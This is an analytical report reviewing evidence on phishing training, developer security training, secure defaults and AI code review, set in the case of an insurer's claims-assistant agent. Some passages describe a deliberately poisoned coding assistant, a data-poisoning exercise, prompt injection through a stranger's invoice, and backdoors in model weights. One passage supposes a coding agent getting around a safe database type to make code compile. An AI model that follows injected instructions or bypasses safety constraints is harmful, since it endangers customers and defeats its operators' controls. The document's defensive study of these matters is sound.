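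The six-week trial compared training with a reminder alone. Some employees who entered their login details on a fake website saw a training page. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed again. The control group received neither. Both the page and the email made people less likely to enter their details again, but only the email significantly reduced clicks.

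Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly by reminding people of the danger, and that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge. This fits the short visits at UC San Diego Health, but the email also contained a threat, so the reminder may not explain the whole effect. The numbers were also small, with ten people in the control group entering their details all three times, compared with one in the group that saw only the page and two in the group that received only the email.

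Rozema and Davis tested video lectures with a quiz, and the same lectures followed by interactive exercises. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the email. Regulations required the company to train nearly everyone, so the untrained group had only 462 people. This made the 95% confidence interval wide, from about 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more. A large benefit is unlikely, but training could have helped as much as it did at UC San Diego Health without the researchers detecting it.

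Rozema and Davis were more optimistic in an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), which said interactive training increased reporting by 37%. Its abstract gives a sample of about 4,000 people. In the larger study, 9.9% of people with interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained people, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Why a meta-analysis looks more favourable

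Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled the results of 69 studies in their meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, and found that training had a substantial overall benefit. They measured the benefit as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

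| What the studies measured | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Predictors of behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Most of the disagreement with the field trials disappears when knowledge and attitudes are considered separately from behaviour. Training clearly improves what people know and how they feel about security, but its effect on what they do is smaller and much less certain. Prümmer and colleagues overstate their results when they write of a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour, because the interval for that effect includes both no effect and a large benefit.

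The UC San Diego Health result is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.06 under a standard conversion, roughly a sixth of the average for behaviour. The meta-analysis could not include that trial because the last search for studies was in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

The study setting probably explains part of the remaining gap. Dameff and Mirian (2025) point out in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that favourable studies often took place in laboratories. Lab volunteers have set time aside and know that someone is watching. Volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on the training, longer than almost anyone at UC San Diego Health did.

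The effects of training can also fade. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people scored better on security quizzes right after a course but had returned to their original level four or five months later. In another study, the improvement was gone after a month. Testing people on the day of the course therefore measures the effect at its strongest. Fading is a less convincing explanation for the weak result of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, because people who kept clicking received a new lesson each time and had learned little in the first place.

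### What the trials mean for developers

Some of these findings probably apply to developers too. Completing a course is poor evidence that someone works differently. On average, 84% of employees at UC San Diego Health were up to date with their annual training, but the date of their last course didn't help predict who would click on a phishing link. Developers will also forget what they don't use. Someone who gives an agent a new tool once a year may have forgotten a lesson on permissions by the time they need it. Developers also have limited attention. Bappy and colleagues observed engineers who knew about relevant flaws but didn't think of them while using a coding assistant.

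The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. None of these trials measured how anyone designs or reviews software, and Lain and colleagues caution that the results of their 15-month trial may not apply to software engineering companies.

Developers may have more to learn from a course than the employees in the six-week trial. Even employees who had repeatedly fallen for the emails told interviewers that the training contained nothing new or useful. By contrast, nearly half the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues had never heard of attacks on models.

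Developers also have more time. A phishing email interrupts other work and is meant to look ordinary, and most people decide within seconds whether to click. A developer who decides which addresses the claims assistant may email can spend an hour on it, use a checklist, test the result and change it the next day. But unlike a click in a phishing test, a bad design decision can affect every claim for months.

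A phishing email sent to 20 people succeeds if one of them clicks, so each additional recipient increases the risk, whereas each additional reviewer in a design review makes it more likely that someone notices a flaw. Suppose three developers each have a 40% chance of noticing that the claims assistant can look up any customer. All three miss it 22% of the time (0.6³). If training raises each person's chance to 50%, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). In practice, the benefit will be smaller, because colleagues who took the same course tend to overlook the same things. Still, a modest improvement in each person can help more in a design review than in a phishing attack.

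But developers don't give all their decisions this much thought. When they install a package that a coding assistant suggests, or approve an agent's tenth command of the morning, they are in much the same position as someone working through a full inbox. They decide quickly, in the middle of another task, and a dangerous request looks like the others. For these decisions, the phishing trials are a fairly good guide, and the insurer shouldn't expect much from a course. A package installer that skips anything published in the last three days still works when the developer isn't paying attention.

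## Whether security training changes what developers build

Outcomes in the phishing trials were easy to count because each employee either clicked or didn't. The equivalent for a course on AI security is the number of dangerous flaws in the applications that developers build afterwards, and an expert has to read a lot of code to count them. Most studies of developer training measure something easier, such as whether participants liked the course or how they did on a quiz. A few examine code that people wrote in an experiment. Employers pay for training to improve the code that developers write at work, but evidence about that code is the scarcest.

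### Satisfaction and attitudes

Nazari and colleagues report seven people's ratings of SecureAI, the course at Loyola University Chicago. The two who rated the first version called its lectures excellent. The five who rated the second gave its lectures an average of 3.2 out of 5 and the clarity of its lab assignments 2.8. Such ratings can help an organiser improve the labs, but people can enjoy a lecture without learning much from it.

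Kakkad and colleagues tested a capture-the-flag exercise with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, nearly all of whom had done such exercises before. The students had 15 minutes for each of two challenges. In the first, they had to type sentences into a small text classifier for an imaginary bakery until it recognised six kinds of product with at least 80% confidence, and twelve succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of the bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake a bestselling cookie for something else. None succeeded, although eight thought the time was sufficient.

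The researchers measured success by asking the students before and after the challenges how far they agreed with four statements. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning didn't change, and they were slightly less convinced that such exercises were a good way to learn security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach "effectively engages interest" in attacks on machine learning, but this somewhat overstates the result because the students were volunteers who were already enthusiasts. The exercise also gives little reason to think the students could prevent a poisoning attack, since none of them could carry one out and the researchers didn't test whether they could defend a model.

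### Knowledge

The abstract of the SecureAI paper mentions 78 participants and reports that they learned more about AI security and got better at finding vulnerabilities and implementing protections. The numbers in the body of the paper are much smaller:

| | First version (2024) | Second version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 26 | 30 |
| Took a knowledge test beforehand | No scores reported | 19 |
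| Completed the course | 5 | 11 |
| Answered the final survey | 2 | 5 |

Enrolment adds up to 56. The other 22 people may have attended single workshops, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Both people who answered the first version's final survey got 24 of 30 knowledge questions right. Without scores from before the course, nobody can tell how much of this they learned from it. One of them already assessed threats to AI systems several times a week at work.

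For the second version, the average score on 15 questions about AI security rose from 20% to 56%. But 19 people took the first test and only five took the last, and the paper compares the two groups instead of each person's two results. The five final scores were 14, 12, 7, 6 and 3 out of 15. Two of the five assessed AI threats several times a week, but the paper doesn't say whether they were the two who scored highest.

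These five people very likely learned something, but the published averages don't show how much, or rule out that they learned nothing. The 19 people averaged 20% at the start, which is about 57 correct answers in total (19 × 15 × 0.20). The five gave 42 correct answers in the final test, and they could also have given 42 at the start if the other 14 people gave only 15 between them.

Nazari and colleagues also conclude that people learned about as much from the shorter version and were more likely to finish it. Completion rose from 19% to 37%, but so few people took part that chance could easily explain the difference. Learning can't be compared because the first version has no scores from before the course. The clearest result is that most people who enrolled in either version didn't finish. Both versions ran in the evening, so fewer people might drop out if an employer held its training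 during working hours.

Neither version showed whether participants could secure a system. The paper's methods include an analysis of their projects, but its results contain only survey answers, test scores and an evaluator's observations.

### What developers do when nobody mentions security

Even a reliable quiz result shows only what developers can recall when asked. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and the other half that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use. A secure program stores a hash of each password, calculated with a random value called a salt, instead of the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords.

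The students who hadn't received the security request stored the passwords in plain text. Some of them understood security well but didn't apply what they knew, while some students who knew very little wrote secure code. Half of each group used a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords safely, but the function helped only those who thought to use it.

Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) report in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* that 70% of the students who were asked for a secure solution attempted one, compared with 10% of those who weren't asked. With ten students in each group, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Even so, none of the solutions met the academic standards of the time.

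The students who were not asked to store passwords securely said they would have done so in a product for a company. Naiakshina and others therefore repeated the experiment with freelancers who believed they were working for a company. According to Hallett and colleagues, the freelancers also rarely stored passwords securely unless asked to. Some used Base64, which only rewrites a password in different characters that anyone can convert back.

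A general request to plan ahead seems to help much less than a request for security. Hallett and colleagues asked 138 developers to write code that stores a password, and asked some of them to write a specification first. On a seven-point scale for protections such as a random salt, those asked for a specification averaged 1.03 points and the others averaged 0.47. Only 53 of the 138 scored any points, and only two met good industry practice. The researchers conclude that lists of what developers must do are not working. Nobody in the experiment received such a list, so this conclusion goes beyond its results, but it fits the fact that detailed guidance on passwords had been available for years.

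Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, found the same gap among students who used a coding assistant. All 61 were in an undergraduate security class, and 51 had already completed a course on security. The researchers had poisoned the assistant's model so that it would suggest insecure code for two short tasks:

- For encryption, it suggested a method that turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, which leaves patterns visible.
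- For running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add commands of their own if the program passes on untrusted text.

The students could change or reject any suggestion, but 58 of the 61 submitted the insecure encryption in the first task, and 60 submitted insecure code in the second. Before the tasks, 31 students had said that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, yet 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. The three students who avoided it were all in this group, so distrust may help a little, but it isn't enough to keep most students from submitting insecure code.

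Park and colleagues see this as a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the students would have recognised the weak encryption if asked about it. A student can pass a security course without remembering this method. The high failure rate also applies to a model the researchers had trained to give bad advice, and an ordinary assistant would often suggest something better.

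After the tasks, each student received a report on the flaws in their code. Among the 21 whose answers the researchers could match, the number who distrusted the security of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers didn't give them another programming task, so nobody knows whether the more sceptical students would have written safer code. Scepticism had helped little the first time, so there isn't much reason to assume they would have.

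Prompting developers to think about security also seems to matter when they review someone else's code. The experiment in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) suggests that whether they notice a flaw depends partly on security warnings, practical knowledge and familiarity with a concrete attack. This supports showing the insurer's developers a malicious invoice that causes a leak, rather than only telling them to validate inputs.

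### What developers do when someone does mention it

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Berens and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through Upwork to build a small Python web application where users could log in and manage a list of links. They asked all the developers to pay attention to security. A third of the developers used no AI tool, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers then checked the 138 working solutions for five common types of flaw and gave one point for each type a developer had avoided.

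The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, but these differences were not statistically significant. Even when explicitly asked for security, developers avoided only about two of the five flaws. Around 95% of the applications were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Asking for security can remind developers of what they know but can't teach them about unfamiliar flaws, which a course could at least do.

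Developers with more programming experience wrote somewhat safer code. According to the paper's text, an extra standard deviation of experience (roughly five years) raised the chance of avoiding a given flaw from 30% to 38%, an odds ratio of 1.43. The paper's results table lists an odds ratio of 1.23, which would raise the chance to only about 35%. Either way the link is weak, since experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

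Experience with security made no significant difference to developers' scores. Those who had some averaged 1.95 points, while those without averaged 2.20. Jost and colleagues counted developers as experienced if they had taken a security course, worked on security measures or dealt with the subject in their spare time. They didn't assign anyone to a course or test what the participants remembered from one. The result is a reason not to assume that a developer with "security training" on their CV writes secure code, but it provides little evidence about what a good course could achieve.

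An earlier experiment with GitHub users by Acar and others found a similar pattern. Jost and colleagues report that years of experience affected the security of the code, but Naiakshina and colleagues note that a background in security did not. In one of Naiakshina's later studies, however, years of Java programming had no significant effect.

### A training package tested on code

Unlike the studies above, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, trained developers and then examined their code. Each of the 12 participants built the server side of a user-management system twice, once before the training and once after it. The system included functions such as login, password reset, administrator roles and document handling.

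All the developers used the same model, GPT-5.2, and started each time from the same project, which had no finished functions. The two sets of tasks were similar in difficulty. Half the developers did set A first and the other half did set B first, so that an easier second set couldn't explain an improvement. The tasks described what the system should do but didn't prescribe any protections.

The training package had three parts:

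- lessons on security
- a way of thinking about software in layers, which helps a developer work out whether a protection belongs in, for example, the web framework or the application's own rules
- a template for prompts, in which the developer states what the code should do, which software versions it uses, who may access what, how it should handle bad input and errors, and which security assumptions apply

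Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 24 programs, then agreed on a list of confirmed weaknesses. The total fell from 162 before training to 111 after. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5 and high-severity ones from 80 to 54, while medium and low ones changed little. The researchers also scored severity, giving four points to each critical weakness, three to high, two to medium and one to low. The total score fell 38%, from 432 to 267.

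Nine developers improved their severity score, two stayed the same and one got worse. The researchers report a p-value of 0.0059 from a test that leaves out the two unchanged scores and ranks the other ten changes by size. If improvement and decline were equally likely for each person, all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of improvements and declines would be equally likely. Only six of these are at least as one-sided as the actual result (6 ÷ 1,024 = 0.0059), so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement.

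The gains were concentrated in a few areas:

| Kind of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Login, password rules and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Authorisation, meaning who may see or change what | 30 | 14 |
| Logs and error messages that reveal too much | 28 | 20 |
| Cryptography, passwords, keys and other sensitive data | 16 | 15 |
| Availability and resistance to abuse | 13 | 15 |
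| Configuration and debugging functions | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions and requests from the browser | 8 | 8 |
| All others | 8 | 5 |

Kharma and colleagues suggest the training helped most where a developer can state a requirement in a prompt, such as "users may open only their own documents". Cryptography and protection against abuse depend more on the framework's defaults and specialist knowledge. The training also emphasised login and authorisation, so the results partly reflect what the developers were taught.

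The trained developers still left an average of 9.25 weaknesses per program, and their 12 programs together had 59 of high or critical severity. The insurer would therefore still need someone to check the code after such a course.

### What else could explain the improvement

Given the p-value, the second programs were probably better for a reason other than chance, but that reason could have been practice rather than training. Every developer wrote the first programs before the training. By the second attempt, they had spent hours with the same framework, model and kind of system, and might have done better without any lessons. Switching the order of the task sets doesn't solve this, because developers still got practice before the second set.

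The average severity score per developer fell by 13.75 points, from 36.00 to 22.25, but without an untrained group that also built two programs, we can't tell how much practice contributed. If such a group had improved by five points, only 8.75 points could be credited to the training. Kharma and colleagues reasonably argue that practice is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent improvement, but practice could also help nearly everyone. Gains were concentrated in the subjects they taught, which is better evidence for the training. However, there were only eight session weaknesses to begin with, so the lack of change there doesn't mean much.

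The password experiments suggest that the training may have mainly reminded developers to use what they already knew, rather than teaching them something new. Before the training, nobody had mentioned security in the tasks. Afterward, the developers had just had security lessons and could guess what the researchers would look for. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need a group that received no lessons, only a sentence such as "make sure that this is secure". If that group did nearly as well, the insurer could get much of the benefit by adding a line to each task description.

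The reviewers, who were the paper's first two authors, could also have influenced the result. The paper mentions no step to hide from them which programs were written after the training, and a reviewer who expected an improvement might rate a borderline weakness in those programs as high rather than critical. Such bias can't easily explain the whole effect, because the total number of weaknesses also fell significantly, but it makes the 79% drop in critical weaknesses less certain than the 31% drop overall.

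The researchers tested the three parts of the package together, so the study can't show which part worked. If most of the benefit came from the prompt template, a company could save money by handing out the template and skipping the lessons. Developers with up to five years of experience improved more than the others, from an average of 14.3 weaknesses to 8.2, but each group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance.

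Nobody tested the developers again after a few months, when they might have forgotten the lessons or stopped using the template. *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (Islam, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) did test whether developers still benefit from a different kind of help after it is removed. The study gave junior developers, 56 in all, tools for securing code, including a new one that marks the lines that cause a flaw. Those who had used the new tool were later better at securing code without help than those who had used other tools. The abstract puts this advantage at 17.0% and the introduction at 9%, so the size of the effect is unclear. The comparison also didn't include developers who had taken a course. Still, it is worth testing at work whether developers can learn from feedback on their own mistakes.

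### Code at work

A brief search found no study that compared the code developers wrote at work before and after security training, though one may exist. The nearest evidence is surveys from industrial companies. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) evaluates a training game for professional developers by asking them to rate statements such as "I feel more prepared to work with static code analysis tools" (tools that search code for flaws without running it). A survey of professionals is more relevant to the insurer than one of students, but developers who feel prepared may not use the tools at work.

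For *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, Gasiba and Lechner (2021) surveyed more than 190 industrial developers about whether they knew and followed secure coding guidelines. They also cite a US Department of Homeland Security estimate that 90% of software vulnerabilities come from defects in design and code. Both suggest that developers need to do better, but neither shows that a course would help, because deadlines or poor tools could cause the same defects. *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (2021) notes that there were very few empirical results on how far developers comply with such guidelines.

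Training could have a weaker or stronger effect at work than in the experiments. The developers in the Kharma study started with an almost empty project and had no colleagues to persuade. The insurer's developers have to change an existing system, and another team may refuse them the restricted login they need. But they can ask a colleague to review a design, and they work on the same application for months, so they have more chances to apply a lesson and correct a mistake.

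### Attacks on AI components

The brief search also found no study that measured whether training leads developers to better protect the AI parts of an application, for example by vetting model files or restricting an agent's tools. SecureAI taught some related subjects but tested participants with questions. Students in the Kakkad exercise tried to poison a model but didn't have to defend one. Park and colleagues used a poisoned model, but they measured whether students noticed insecure code, not whether the students could choose a trustworthy assistant.

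The Kharma study covered ordinary web flaws. The developers used a language model to write the code, but the weaknesses the researchers describe also occur in programs without one. The results don't show whether these developers could stop a prompt injection.

Some of what they learned could still be useful for the claims assistant, because its most important protections are limits in ordinary code, and authorisation was one of the areas with the largest gains. A developer who has learned to check who may open a document can do the same for the customer lookup. But in a normal web application, the request comes from a logged-in user, while in the claims assistant it comes from a model that may be following instructions in a stranger's invoice. A developer who doesn't know this may give the model all the permissions of a trusted employee. A course for the insurer would have to teach this difference,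 which the Kharma study didn't test.

The results are less encouraging for the missing daily limit on automatic payments. Such a limit caps the damage a fault or an attacker can do by repeating an action, rather than controlling who may take it. The closest category in the Kharma study is availability and resistance to abuse, where developers left 15 weaknesses after training, two more than before.

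## Choosing between training, secure defaults and review

The insurer could add a lesson on payment limits to its course. Alternatively, the team that runs the payment service could give every connected application a daily limit of €50,000 that applies until a manager raises it. This is a secure default, a setting that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it. The limit would protect the claims assistant even if none of its developers had taken the course.

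### The case against relying on education

Training has to work every time a developer makes a decision that affects security. If trained developers write a database query safely 99% of the time, an application with 100 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsafe query (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an attacker may need only one. Developers also forget lessons and change jobs. If a fifth of the trained developers leave each year and their replacements get no course, about half the original group remains after three years (0.8³ = 51%).

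*Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google (Kern, 2025), concludes that educating developers and hunting for bugs have not reduced the most dangerous flaws enough. Kern explains that many common operations are safe only if the developer guarantees some condition. For example, a database query is safe only if no part of the command comes from an untrusted source. But the text may have passed through many other functions first, so checking this can require understanding the whole program.

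Google keeps the risky operation out of application code. Its database library accepts commands only as a special type of text, which developers are meant to assemble from pieces written in the program's source code. If a developer passes ordinary text from a user as a command, the program doesn't compile.

Some ordinary libraries offer similar protection on a smaller scale. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, researchers asked models for a function that returns an image by name. Google's Gemini wrote code that would open any file the request named, even outside the image folder. IBM's watsonx used a library function that only opens files inside the folder.

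Google took the same approach to cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in another user's browser. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) states that decades of code inspection and testing had not reliably eliminated it. *Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) lists 21 protections that Google's web frameworks switch on automatically, so application owners don't need to know they exist. The hundreds of applications built on these frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. According to Kern, the hundreds of applications that use the safe database library have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. A small team of experts maintains these libraries for thousands of developers.

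In languages such as C and C++, a mistake can make a program read or write outside the memory reserved for it, which may let an attacker take control. Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent most such mistakes, and Google began to favour them for new Android code around 2019. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

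Vander Stoep estimates that Android has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in 5 million lines, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million (the top of a 95% interval), which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have had longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code, so the gap may shrink somewhat.

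Using Rust, which is safer than C++, doesn't seem to have slowed Android's developers down. They rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Teams may have chosen Rust for the parts of Android that suited it best, though many of the same developers work in both languages.

All these results come from Google's accounts of its own products, and Google didn't randomly assign teams to use the defaults. The evidence is still much stronger than the evidence for training, because whole classes of flaw almost disappeared from working products for years, whereas the best result for a course is a 31% drop in weaknesses among 12 developers tested immediately afterwards. The insurer can't build its own web framework, but it can choose one with similar protections.

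Secure defaults work only if developers get the safe option without having to think about it. In the password experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, by contrast, developers had to choose to use the safe, ready-made function.

### What defaults still require from people

Someone still has to build each secure default correctly, and the people who work on the exceptions need training. Kern acknowledges that experts need to reason carefully about the code inside a safe library. Android's use of Rust is the best-documented success for secure defaults, but about 4% of its Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers take responsibility for some of the guarantees that the compiler normally provides. A mistake in unsafe code nearly became Android's first Rust memory-safety vulnerability in a public release. Another default, a memory allocator that puts protected gaps around large blocks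 of memory, turned the mistake into a crash instead of an opening for attackers. Google responded partly by developing a new training module on unsafe code.

Developers also have to recognise when a default doesn't fit. If the default is to load only safetensors files, a developer still has to decide whether to allow a publisher's extra code. Kern notes that a determined programmer could get around the safe database type by rebuilding a stranger's text one character at a time, but he considers this very unlikely among trusted developers. It would be worth testing whether a coding agent would do this when told to make a program compile.

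Google's defaults work well partly because the same rules are right for almost every web application. Kern's earlier article *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* recommends designing protections for a whole type of application, which spreads the work over many applications of that type. This approach is harder to apply to agents because the right permissions depend on the job. The claims assistant should never change a customer's bank account, but an assistant at a bank might need to. A supplier can start every agent with no permissions, but the developer then has to decide which to add.

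Developers can easily believe they have restricted an agent when they haven't. Claude Code reads instructions from a project's `CLAUDE.md` file, and it has separate settings that block actions regardless of what the model decides. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and identified 870 security rules in them. Only about 4% to 16% of these had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a developer can block the command `npm publish`, but no built-in setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because the model has to judge what counts as a secret.

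Both rules look the same in the file, and nothing tells the developer that one of them needs something more. Yan checked whether a suitable control existed, not whether anyone had switched it on, so the share of rules actually enforced could be even lower. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full. Still, the finding supports teaching developers the difference between an instruction and a permission. It also suggests that coding tools should warn developers when nothing enforces a rule.

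### Giving security instructions to coding models

When a model writes the code, the insurer could put its security lessons into the prompt. A team can add the same instructions to every task, and new employees get them on their first day. Without such instructions, people seldom bring up security. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that users asked few questions about the security of the code in real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

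Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested such a template on 400 web applications. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 specified applications twice, once from a neutral prompt and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph asked for specific protections, such as hashed passwords and secure cookies. Several scanners then searched all the applications for weaknesses:

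| Average per application | Neutral prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner findings, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Scanner findings, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Packages listed by the application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages listed by the application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

After adjusting for differences between the applications, Andročec estimates that the paragraph reduced findings by 35%. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. These are unconfirmed scanner reports, but the same scanners checked both versions. Most of the improvement was in problems such as missing security headers, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. A good web framework can handle many of these by default, so the paragraph might help a team less if it already uses one.

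The added packages are a serious side effect. High-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344, roughly in line with the number of packages. The models often added login or session packages even to applications that had no users. Warnings also varied with which package the models chose for the same job. Among the JavaScript applications built with the security paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages that bring in many components for compiling code, and they averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each. Another 12 used only simpler equivalents and had none. Andročec therefore suggests naming both the protection and the package in the prompt. The models chose the packages themselves, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the advice is easy to follow. Someone with security knowledge still has to choose the package and remove requirements that the application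 doesn't need.

Instructions helped much less in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Five models each wrote code for 50 security-sensitive tasks, with and without an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against numbers that grow too large for their allotted space. With the instruction, 152 of 250 programs had a flaw (60.8%), compared with 162 (64.8%) without it. Memory-allocation flaws were about as common either way. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool counted the flaws.

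The two results don't necessarily conflict. An instruction can easily get a model to add a standard setting, but avoiding an arithmetic error requires careful work on each line.

Andročec's models also wrote code from scratch, whereas the insurer's developers are changing an existing system. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 requests for new features in real projects. Andročec reports that only 11.8% of the best agent's solutions were secure, and that hints about likely vulnerabilities didn't solve the problem. Newer agents may do better.

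In an existing project, the surrounding code may matter more than the prompt. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote more secure code when nearby code already protected against the relevant flaw, even if nobody told them to follow it. They also copied insecure patterns. A properly restricted customer lookup can therefore serve as an example for later code, but an agent may copy the unrestricted lookup if the insurer's developers leave it in place.

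### Having a model review the code

Blain and Noiseux also asked models for a security review of 89 pieces of code that the models had written and in which the company's tool had proved a flaw. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so a separate review is worthwhile even when the same model wrote the code.

But all 89 pieces of code were flawed, so the test did not measure false alarms. A model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Suppose a reviewing model flags 78.7% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, it will correctly flag about 39 and wrongly flag 190. Only 17% of its warnings will be correct, so developers may learn to ignore them.

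Conventional scanners miss flaws too. In the same study, six widely used ones together caught only two of 90 proven flaws. This exaggerates their general weakness, because many of the flaws were arithmetic errors of the kind the researchers' own tool specialises in finding. A flaw also counted as proven if some input would trigger it in the code as written, but the rest of a real application might never let that input through. Still, the insurer shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that a program is safe.

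A model's review can also discourage people from looking for problems themselves. In *Enabling Secure Coding*, Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues (2025) tested a training platform with 18 industrial developers, who had to search for vulnerabilities before they could ask an AI assistant. The researchers conclude that the assistant is useful as a "second pair of eyes" but can encourage over-reliance. Most of this evidence is the participants' opinions after a short exercise. Searching before asking the assistant is still sensible, and for important changes the insurer could have developers write down their own concerns before they read the model's review.

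It isn't clear whether models or people write safer code. Egli and Balebako (2026) found in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that existing comparisons contradict each other and often give models and people different tasks or instructions. But the case for training doesn't depend on the answer, because a reviewing model may notice that the claims assistant can make unlimited payments, but the right limit depends on how much the insurer can afford to lose and how many claims arrive after a storm.

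Training developers is therefore still useful when models write much of the code, though the content should change. Developers need less practice in remembering the safe form of a database query and more in stating requirements, choosing components, setting permissions and judging warnings. The study by Kharma and colleagues offers some support, since the developers in it also worked with a model.

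### A comparison for 100 flaws

Suppose a company's developers would introduce 100 flaws next year without new measures, and half of those flaws would belong to one class. A training course that prevents 30% of all flaws would leave 70. A secure default that prevents 90% of that one class would prevent 45 flaws and leave 55.

With both the course and the default, 38.5 flaws remain if the course prevents 30% of the flaws the default would stop and 30% of those it would miss. The default leaves 55 flaws, five from its own class and 50 from the others, and the course prevents 30% of these (55 × 0.7 = 38.5).

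The ranking depends on how common the default's class is:

| Class's share of all flaws | Remaining with training | Remaining with the default | Remaining with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 82 | 57.4 |
| 33.3% | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| 50% | 70 | 55 | 38.5 |
| 80% | 70 | 28 | 19.6 |

The secure default does better than the course if the class of flaw it prevents makes up more than a third of the flaws. These figures are only illustrative, and 30% probably overstates the effect of a course whose lessons fade.

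The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the 30 flaws the course prevents are all in the class the default covers. The course leaves 20 flaws in that class and the default reduces them to two, so 52 remain in total, only three fewer than with the default alone. If the course instead prevents 30 flaws in the other classes, only 25 remain. A company that introduces a good default should therefore spend less teaching time on the flaws the default covers and more on the others.

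The comparison also treats all flaws as equal. One missing payment limit could cost the insurer more than 20 missing security headers would, so the insurer should weight each class of flaw by its likely loss before choosing.

### Assigning the insurer's risks

A secure default works best when one rule is right in almost every case, and an automated check works best when a program can recognise the fault. Expert review costs more, so it should be kept for rare decisions with serious consequences. Training suits frequent decisions that depend on the situation, including when to ask an expert.

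| Risk | Main protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection and cross-site scripting | Default: a framework that blocks unsafe commands and page content | The same rules fit nearly every application, and Google's results are very good |
| A model file that runs code | Default: load only safetensors files and block publishers' extra code | Few applications need an exception, and an expert can approve those |
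| A malicious package published today | Default: a three-day delay | Developers install packages quickly, in the middle of other work |
| A fault that repeats payments all weekend | Default: a daily limit in the payment service | The limit works even if the developers didn't foresee the fault |
| Packages with known flaws, or keys left in code | Automated check on every change | A program can compare packages with a list and search for text that looks like a key |
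| A false document in the policy store | Automated check: regular test claims for every exclusion | The wording may look genuine, but a wrong payment decision is easy to detect |
| A backdoor in downloaded weights | Expert review of the publisher and of what the model can affect | Ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor, and the insurer rarely adopts a new model |
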